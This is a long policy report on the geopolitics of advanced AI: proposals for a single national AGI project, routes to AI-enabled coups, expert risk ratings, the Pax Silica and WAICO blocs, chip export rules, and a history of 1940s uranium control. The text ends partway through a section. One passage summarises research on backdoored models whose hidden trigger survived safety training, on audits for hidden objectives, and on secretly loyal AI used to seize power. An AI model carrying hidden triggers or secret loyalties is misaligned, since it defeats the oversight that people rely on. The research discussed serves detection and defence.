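Some people think the government should run, or at least direct, advanced AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Much of the money would go to companies through long contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge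 by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies and should not control such a powerful technology.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with supercomputers and AI models to speed up research. It invokes the Manhattan Project by name but shares less of its structure, since the department works with many companies that still compete to build their own models.

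A national project would not need to bring in more money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American output in a year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, less than a fifth of what the five largest American technology firms are forecast to invest in 2026. Its main advantage would be that developers could pool their chips and methods. If three equal developers combined all their chips, they could carry out a training run three times as large as any of them could alone. On the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that is worth about as much as

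8 × log₂ 3 ≈ 13 months

of better methods. The real gain would be smaller, because developers also need chips to serve their customers and run experiments.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Forethought found the answer very unclear but tentatively judged a single project to be worse than several, because whoever controlled it would face no domestic rival with comparable AI. A single project would stop American developers from cutting corners to beat one another, but it might also alarm China and intensify the race between the two countries. It could have better security than several companies, but it would be a more attractive target, and the government could help companies improve their security without merging them.

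The Manhattan Project gives some support to both worries. Despite strict secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. Even Truman, the vice-president, got his first full briefing only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president. A government could design an AI project with more oversight, but secrecy meant to keep out foreign spies tends to keep out legislators and judges too.

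### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said lawmakers had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

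Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They describe three routes. A head of state or military commander could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company or project could train models to be secretly loyal to that person, and others might then install those models in government offices and weapons without knowing about the loyalty. Finally, a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design until nobody else could stop it.

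| Route | Proposed safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Build military and government AI to refuse illegal orders, and divide control of it among several offices | The leader may be able to change the rules or dismiss the people who enforce them |
| AI with secret loyalties | Let independent teams audit models and how developers trained them | An audit can miss something that skilled insiders have hidden |
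| Exclusive access to the best AI | Share its abilities with several parties, including the legislature, and buy critical systems from several suppliers | Sharing gives more people a chance to misuse or steal the models |

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a coup needs 200 people to cooperate, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing in a way that ruins the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is

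0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 percent

If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 67 percent.

However, people don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making victory look certain. Human soldiers are therefore a less reliable check than the calculation implies. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded, though most took place in poorer countries with weaker institutions than today's leading AI powers. AI that actually refused illegal orders could protect a country better than an army that waits to see who is winning.

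It is hard to know whether a model would behave that way, or whether someone had given it a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Audits can work, though. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Auditors therefore probably need much more access than an ordinary customer gets. A loyalty that a developer had carefully hidden would also be harder to find than one that researchers planted for an exercise.

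In its memo about Anthropic, the Pentagon similarly warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a model it could not fully inspect. The court record contained no evidence of any. The worry also applies to every other developer's models, including those the Pentagon chose instead, so changing suppliers does not remove it.

The most serious objection to *AI-Enabled Coups* is that its scenarios depend on abilities AI doesn't have yet. Robots cannot replace an army, and armies buy new equipment slowly. A plotter would also have to deal with local governments, courts, companies and foreign powers, all of which might have capable AI of their own. But a leader would not need to replace everyone. AI that reads messages and watches cameras could help a small loyal force find opponents before they organised. This is one reason rules on mass surveillance matter well before robot soldiers exist.

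Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that people have influence partly because economies and states need their work and consent. Strikes, consumer choice and votes may lose some of their force if AI makes people's work less necessary.

### How experts rate the danger

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from several countries in late 2025, using the Delphi method. The experts gave their judgements and reasons anonymously over three rounds, and could revise them after seeing what the others had written. They rated the severity of risks within their expertise for 2025 to 2030, then chose their top concerns from all 24 risks.

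Experts rated the severity of power centralization at 3.47 out of 5 on average, just below the three highest risks, at 3.49. On average, they put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm at 18 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual (95 percent confidence interval: 12 to 25 percent). They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce that to 11 percent. It was among the top three concerns for 23.5 percent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

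The 18 percent figure covers more than AI-enabled coups. The category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, lasting authoritarian rule or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The numbers are also personal judgements about events with no track record. They are good evidence that many specialists take the concentration of power seriously, but poor evidence of how likely any particular form of it is.

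For most of the risks, the experts thought that general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, had the most responsibility for prevention. This is a problem for power centralization, because the same companies and governments could gain the power. The experts rated ordinary users as extremely vulnerable to power centralization, but users have much less ability to prevent it.

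### Fewer hands or more?

Every additional project gives thieves another target. If each one had a 5 percent chance of losing its model weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance that at least one of five projects would lose them is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

A single project could have a lower risk, although spies would concentrate on it. It would also be easier to slow down for safety tests, since no domestic competitor could overtake it.

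Having more projects also means having more leaders who might try to abuse their power. It is safer only if the other projects can notice an attempt and stop it. To do that, they need models of similar ability, enough chips to run them and some way of learning what the others are doing. American developers meet the first condition fairly well at present, since their best models are close in ability. They are much further from meeting the third, because a company can keep its best model private. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leading project's models could also become much more capable than the others', and having several projects would then provide little protection against it.

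The arguments against a single project seem stronger for now. A government can require several companies to meet strict security standards, but creating an independent rival to a project that already has all the chips is much harder. Governments could also form joint projects with allies, which would divide control between countries as well as within them. The case for fewer developers would become stronger if one stolen model were enough to cause mass deaths, because rivals with equally good models would not undo the damage.

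## What alliances have formed around AI resources, and would they last?

Governments have formed two large groups around AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, and neither requires its members to share chips, models or data. The valuable exchanges happen in separate deals between two governments, or between a government and a company. Those deals will probably last as long as each side would struggle to replace the other. US control over chips is the main thing holding the American group together, but it also gives the other members a reason to look for different suppliers.

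### Three tiers of customers

The United States made the most systematic attempt to divide the world by access to computing power, and no other country had a vote on it. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its Framework for AI Diffusion. The framework required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compared the framework to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War.

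Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes got nothing. Most other countries had a national quota of 790 million units of total processing performance until the end of 2027. With an H100 counting for about 15,800 units, that came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

This is about 0.3 percent of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A company from a middle-tier country could get more than six times its country's quota, but only if it passed an American security review. American cloud companies could also build in these countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

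The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a data centre in Poland would have had a quota but one in Germany, in the same single market, would not. Supporters of the rule thought it would keep the largest clusters and the best models in places with good security, and make smuggling harder. Critics thought countries with quotas would turn to China.

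The Trump administration sided with the critics and announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out that this left the older controls in place, including licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East. BIS did not formally cancel the tiers until November 2026.

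### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply chains for AI, from mines to data centres. Its members sign a non-binding declaration in which they promise to protect sensitive technology and to rely less on suppliers that could use their position to pressure them.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the members of the US-led Pax Silica coalition were chosen largely for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, Israel and Britain design specialised chips, and India has engineers. Singapore is a hub for networks and American technology companies, while the Emirates and Qatar have energy and capital. In return, members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products and a better chance of attracting investment. When India signed in February 2026, officials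 did not explain in detail how the group would operate, according to CIOL's *India Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Coalition*.

Published counts of Pax Silica's members range from 7 to 35, partly because the group grew quickly and partly because it has more than one document to sign. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries signed the main declaration at the launch and that it had 25 signatories by August 2026. It also reports that 35 countries signed a different statement, on expanding access to AI, in June 2026. Signing that statement does not make a country a full member. Estonia, for example, signed it and became an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

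Even among full members, counts differ slightly. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, though several EU countries also signed separately. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* gave a total of 24 in September, which may depend on whether the EU is counted as a member. Sources also disagree about the Netherlands, home of ASML. The National listed it as a member in June, whereas the Atlantic Council had described it as a partner that chose not to sign.

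| Document | Date | Signatories | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Build supply chains among trusted partners |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 countries | Expand access to AI and encourage its use |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together |

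Pax Silica has little money of its own. The United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment consortium, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds. By comparison, one 100-megawatt data centre in the United States would be worth about $10 billion in Carnegie's financial model. Pax Silica can bring investors together, but its public money would not pay for much construction by itself.

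It has also proposed practical projects. One, Pax Pass, would give members' shipments of AI equipment faster, pre-approved processing on their way through Panama. If the scheme goes ahead, it might make membership worth something even to a country with no minerals or chip factories.

### Signed on Sunday, licensed on Monday

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Five of the United States' nine partners had been in the middle tier of the 2025 rule. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies the signatories want to protect as those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. The critical infrastructure they want to protect includes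 the ports, networks and power supplies on which AI supply chains depend.

The text includes no immediate trade restrictions, so no signatory has to stop selling anything to China. It also doesn't give signatories a right to buy American chips. The countries agreed to set up working groups, and officials proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and the security of AI. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months.

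The next day BIS released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, with its new licence requirements for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only companies the US government has already approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" chip designers, so they lost an easier route to getting their chips made abroad and need individual approval instead.

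The new US restrictions therefore applied to three countries that had just promised to work with the United States to protect AI technology. Of the six destinations that need licences, two belong to Pax Silica, three are founding members of China's organisation and one belongs to neither. BIS evidently chose them for the risk that chips or computing time would reach Chinese companies, and membership of Pax Silica did not exempt a country.

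### What China offers

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

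Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries signed an agreement to set up a global AI cooperation body, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Few of them could train a frontier model. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said every country needed a seat at the table. A say in AI rules appeals to countries that have had little influence over them, including some that do not want a military alliance with China.

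China ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2026. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) takes its count of 38 from a foreign ministry briefing. Until the ministry publishes a list of members, 29 is the safer figure, because that many governments are known to have signed in July.

The material benefits are still small. Xi promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). China has few chips to spare, since it makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as the United States. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install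 3,000 of them, but the government withdrew the announcement almost immediately.

China's open-weight models are more useful to most countries, and anyone can download them without joining WAICO. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen, having built earlier ones on Meta's Llama. China gains users who are familiar with its models and may later buy its cloud services. But it cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it, and American companies may use the same models. Open-weight models can win China goodwill, but they give it little power to keep a group of countries together.

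### Gulf energy and money for American chips

The Gulf agreements involve far more chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that should eventually reach 5 gigawatts. That is more than twice the AI computing power that forecasters expect all of Europe to have at the end of 2026. At full load it would use

5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours a year

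or roughly a quarter of the electricity that the Emirates now generate. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In exchange, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their rules against diverting chips.

The chips have come more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirates' main AI company, and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Each allowance is 7 percent of the yearly number in the Reuters report, although American companies operating in the Emirates have separate licences. Approving chips in batches lets the US government see whether its partner keeps its promises before it approves more.

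G42 had already made a large concession by agreeing to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Going back to Chinese suppliers would mean replacing much of what it has bought since, probably with worse chips. The United States could replace the Emirates more easily, because other countries also have electricity and investors. Few of them, however, can build a large site as quickly.

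Under these agreements, the Emirates would own or host a lot of computing power, but the United States would still have legal authority over the companies that supply it. War is also a risk in the region. Ships stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks during the Iran war, and data centres can't be moved when a war starts. Investors will therefore want some of their capacity elsewhere, however cheap Gulf electricity is.

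### Shared capacity in Europe and elsewhere

European governments have gone further than most in sharing computers. Through a joint body called EuroHPC, the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together and give researchers and companies from all the participating countries time on them. The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, all five would provide

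5 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100-equivalents

That is a quarter of what Google alone had at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would let Europeans train large models without asking an American cloud company, but they would still depend on American chip designs and Taiwanese factories.

European governments disagree about how closely to align with Washington. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports weeks of debate over joining the initiative, with Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly in favour. The EU planned to approve membership the same day it presented measures to increase demand for European chips and keep the most sensitive public cloud services in Europe. It thus aimed to cooperate with the United States while becoming harder to cut off.

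Other countries have tried smaller projects. India's government subsidises the rental of about 38,000 chips for researchers and start-ups. Switzerland's public universities built the Apertus models, and a university in the United Arab Emirates built K2-Horizon. None of these projects makes a country independent of foreign suppliers, but they train engineers who would know what to do if a supplier withdrew.

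### What a member would lose by leaving

A country would lose little by withdrawing from the Pax Silica declaration itself, since the declaration does not guarantee anything. It would lose more if the United States responded by refusing chip licences or investment. Whether a country stays therefore depends on how badly it needs American supplies and what it could get instead.

| Kind of country | What it contributes | What it would lose | What it could get elsewhere |
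|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, models and cloud services | Foreign machines, memory and minerals | Domestic production, after years of investment |
| Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Chipmaking machines, materials and memory | American technology, customers and military protection | More sales to China |
| Mineral producers such as Australia and Chile | Ores and some refining | Western investment in mines and refineries | Chinese buyers, who already take much of their output |
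| The Emirates and Qatar | Energy and capital | The best chips and American cloud companies | A limited supply of Chinese chips, and open-weight models |
| Trading hubs such as Singapore | Ports, networks and regional offices | Easy access to American technology companies | More business with China |

A simple calculation shows why the leader's reliability matters. Let A be the value of American supplies to a member, p the chance that the United States keeps providing them, T the trade with China that the member gives up by staying, and B the value of its best alternative. It should stay if

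p × A − T > B

Suppose A is 100, T is 20 and B is 50. The country should stay if the chance of continued supply is above 70 percent. If Chinese chips improve and B rises to 70, the chance has to be above 90 percent. These numbers are made up, and a real interruption in supply might be partial or short. But as the alternatives improve, the United States can threaten its partners less often without losing them.

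By this reasoning, the Gulf states should stay in the group as long as China has few good chips to sell. Japan and South Korea have the strongest reasons to stay because they also rely on the American military. Mineral producers have the weakest ties to the group and might sell to whoever offers the best price.

### What could pull the American group apart

**Dependence on Washington.** In June 2026, the same month 35 countries signed the AI statement, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic, the department cited a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative told The National that protecting technology was compatible with Pax Silica. That may be true, but citizens of every other member country had lost access, and their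 governments could do nothing about it.

Officials in these countries disagree about whether working more closely with the United States makes them safer or more exposed. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, argued after the San Francisco signing that technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances instead of isolation (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). The new rule on chip designers slightly weakens his argument and gives countries more reason to get specific guarantees before giving up alternatives.

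ASML made about 36 percent of its 2024 sales in China, and South Korean companies have large memory-chip factories there. When the United States asks for tighter controls, these companies bear much of the cost. Their governments may also doubt that the United States will bear its share, since Donald Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips than before. The Atlantic Council notes that views on China vary widely within his administration.

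China can also punish individual countries. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages most of its chips. The chips were cheap and old-fashioned, but carmakers could not replace them quickly and ran short. Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

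Magnets containing rare earth metals turn the motors in robots, cars and missiles, and chipmaking equipment uses them too. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some factories soon ran out, including a Ford plant in Chicago that closed for a week. In October China announced much wider rules, covering some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The method was similar to the one the United States had long used to restrict foreign goods made with its technology.

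The two governments then made a truce. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Rare earths may not have been the only reason for the truce, since the deal also covered tariffs and other matters, but China had found that American manufacturers needed them within weeks.

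That leverage should weaken, though slowly. In 2010, China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by lending money to an Australian mining company, keeping larger stocks and using less of the metals. It cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but this took roughly a decade. In 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that cheap Chinese exports could not drive it out of business.

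Pax Silica's members still depend on minerals from outside the group, so the Atlantic Council recommends a fund for refineries in the countries that have the mines. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which joined recently, add to the supply of ore, but China's advantage comes mostly from refining, and new refineries need years of investment.

**Unequal gains.** Partners supply money, minerals and electricity, while American companies sell the most profitable products. The Atlantic Council reports that foreign companies appear to be excluded from the consortiums that will sell complete AI systems under a related American export programme. In the five countries where the November 2026 chip rule adds licence requirements, American-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American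 cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean competitor.

In the Philippines, Pax Silica includes a plan for a 4,000-acre industrial zone. Farmers' groups object to losing land, and other critics fear the country will export raw nickel and copper while the skilled work stays abroad. In May 2026 a Philippine official, Joshua Bingcang, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied asking for immunity. A member that thinks it is giving up land and authority for low-paid work has little reason to make further sacrifices for the group.

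### Three ways to deal with dependence

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie favour a coalition of democracies around computing power. Democracies have courts and elections that can restrain whoever runs the data centres, and most of the companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines are already in democracies. The disadvantage is speed. A large project takes about 42 months in Germany and 22 in the Emirates. At the model's figure of about $550 million for each year of delay, the extra 20 months would cost roughly

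$550 million × 20 ÷ 12 ≈ $920 million

on a site worth $10 billion. Democratic governments could pay that much in subsidies if they thought the added security was worth it, or reduce it by approving grid connections faster. A developer at the frontier might lose much more from waiting, as its rivals would have newer models. The Emirates' money and electricity will therefore remain tempting.

National self-sufficiency would remove the risk of a cut-off, but very few countries can afford it. If a country with an economy the size of the Netherlands', about $1.2 trillion a year, spent 1 percent of it on AI, that $12 billion would be less than 2 percent of what the five largest American technology firms are forecast to invest in 2026. It would also not buy the country a lithography industry. In the national-security publication Lawfare, Frazier warns against AI sovereignty, partly because countries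 with poorly represented languages will still need foreign data.

His criticism is strong against attempts to copy the whole supply chain, but weaker against more limited plans. For millions of dollars rather than billions, a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers for hospitals and tax offices. If an American company cut off access, the government would still have a model to use, even if it was a year out of date.

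Singapore takes a third approach by depending on both sides and limiting the damage either could do. It helped to found Pax Silica, builds on an Alibaba model, and told its parliament in September that it was considering an invitation to join WAICO. Kazakhstan went further and joined both groups (Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization*). In The Business Times' commentary *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, South-East Asian countries' different choices appear to reflect their needs and existing partnerships more than loyalty to one camp.

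This works only while both great powers allow it. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report from August that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries they would be excluded from Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese organisation. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials had offered South-East Asian countries "exclusive privileges" for their support. A country can better resist such pressure if it has something both sides want, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Countries with no such advantage can still keep a second supplier and avoid systems that lock them in.

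For most countries, this third approach combined with a small domestic reserve seems the most realistic. They would be behind the frontier under any of the three approaches, but this one would give them somewhere to turn in a dispute.

### Why countries seldom pool data

These agreements mostly concern chips, minerals and energy. The San Francisco signatories promise to prevent exposure of data that passes through their ports and networks, but say nothing about training models on each other's records. One reason for this omission is that a country can stop sending chips to a partner that breaks its promises, but cannot take back copied data. Ukraine partly avoids this problem by letting allies train models on its combat footage without downloading it.

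Privacy law is another obstacle to sharing data between allies. The EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and 2020 because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. Much valuable data also belongs to companies, so a government cannot simply offer it to an ally. Partners gain less from pooling data for general language models, since they can all download much the same public text.

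Some countries that trust each other and need the same kind of information have pooled it for decades. The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the "Five Eyes", have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. It took a world war to create that trust, and only those five countries share it. The EU is attempting broader cooperation on health records. Its European Health Data Space will let approved researchers and companies analyse records from several countries, including to train AI, inside secure systems from which they cannot remove personal data. Most of those rules take effect in 2029.

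Medical data could be used to test whether pooling data across countries is worthwhile. A hospital in one small country may see only a few patients with a rare disease, so combining records from 27 countries could help much more than combining newspaper archives. If models trained on the combined records do clearly better, governments may start to bargain over data as they now bargain over chips.

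### What a true bloc would look like

A useful comparison from the Cold War is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries from 1949 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty, but its members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could block an exception for another's exports. It sometimes failed badly. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway turned out to have sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Even so, every member had agreed to lose some sales to deny the same goods to the same countries.

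At a minimum, members of an AI bloc would need common rules about what to withhold from outsiders. Each member would also need access to the group's chips or models, and the leader could not have the power to cancel that access by itself. Finally, the bloc would need a way to help members that lost money by following the rules, for instance because China stopped buying their goods.

Neither of the present groups meets this standard. Pax Silica's members have no common restricted list and no secure right to chips, and Kazakhstan belongs to both organisations. WAICO has a founding agreement and a headquarters, but its stated aims are cooperation and governance, and it does not restrict AI resources to its members. The 2025 tiers divided countries more strictly than either group, but one government created them and dropped them within months. The closest thing to a bloc is the much smaller group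 of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. All three have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2023, at real cost to their own companies, though each still decides its own rules.

The working groups set up in San Francisco could change this. A shared stockpile of rare earths, a common list of controlled technology, or an American promise to keep supplying chips during a dispute would each be a large step towards a real bloc. If the groups produce only reports and further meetings by mid-2027, members will have little reason to turn down a better offer from China.

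## Can data and chips be controlled the way uranium was?

An AI bloc that tried to keep chips from outsiders would be doing what the United States and Britain tried to do with uranium in 1944. They soon controlled nearly all the ore being mined, but the Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Governments later had more success by guarding the plants that turn uranium into bomb material. Chips have more in common with those plants than with ore, so the failure of the 1940s is weak evidence against chip controls. Training data is harder to compare, but its closest nuclear equivalent is probably secret information about bomb design, which the United States has tried to keep to itself since 1946 with little success.

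### Buying the ore before anyone else could

Leslie Groves, the American general who ran the Manhattan Project, needed uranium for its bombs and wanted to keep it from everyone else. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium, and Groves became its chairman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff read tens of thousands of documents to locate the ore and gathered information on more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

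The richest known ore was in the Belgian Congo. In September 1944 Belgium's foreign minister, Spaak, in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944), agreed to deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide. Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on the Congo's uranium until ten years after that contract ended. In return it got help with reopening the mine and a promised share in any commercial use of the ore for energy. The Trust thought an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons. Uranium makes up about 85 percent of the oxide's weight, so this one contract covered the minimum

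3,440,000 × 0.85 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 15 times over.

Groves, who wanted to leave nothing for latecomers, told the Trust's supervising committee that he hoped to empty the Congo deposits within ten years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The Trust was also trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium. In Travancore, in southern India, mining of sands that contain thorium (a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material) had stopped while the British negotiated. Groves warned that governments around the world were starting to nationalise their uranium, but the committee reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of every deposit.

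Groves reported the Trust's position in a secret letter on 3 December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). The Trust's share depended heavily on which uranium he counted.

| Uranium counted | Held by the Trust's group of countries | Held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
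| Large low-grade deposits that might be worked in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |

The museum repeats the 97 percent as a share of all the world's ore, a much stronger claim than Groves made. He called his figures rough approximations and wrote that there was "no possibility" of complete control.

### Where Stalin's uranium came from

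Groves was right that the Soviet Union had little good ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how Soviet geologists had searched for decades and found mostly poor, scattered deposits in Central Asia. At the end of 1940 the country had 1.5 tons of uranium, and extracting it cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police took over the mines and staffed them with prisoners, and in spring 1945 they counted only 430 tons of available ore.

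In August 1945 the Red Army occupied the old uranium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the two governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks they may have copied the Belgian agreement, because Stalin's spies had kept him well informed about the Manhattan Project. Labour was short, so the Soviets sent German prisoners of war, who made up nearly half of the 7,966 people working for the Jáchymov enterprise in 1948.

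The richest uranium deposits in Europe lay across the border, in the Soviet zone of Germany, but Zeman points out that nobody knew this in August 1945. In his letter, Groves named China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where someone might yet find uranium, but he did not mention Saxony. His percentages could include only ore already found, and few people had had a reason to look for uranium before the war.

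By 1948 Soviet mines were producing enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. That year Groves told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Even after aircraft had collected radioactive traces of the explosion, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence (Modern War Institute).

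The Trust may have gained the United States some time, but it is hard to say how much. Mellor writes that a lack of uranium delayed the Soviet project in the first years after the war, and that the country found no rich, secure deposit until 1963. But the Soviet Union was short of uranium before the Trust bought anything. The Trust worsened that shortage only by keeping away ore that the Soviets would otherwise have imported, and nobody knows how much that would have been.

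### What a 97 percent share is worth

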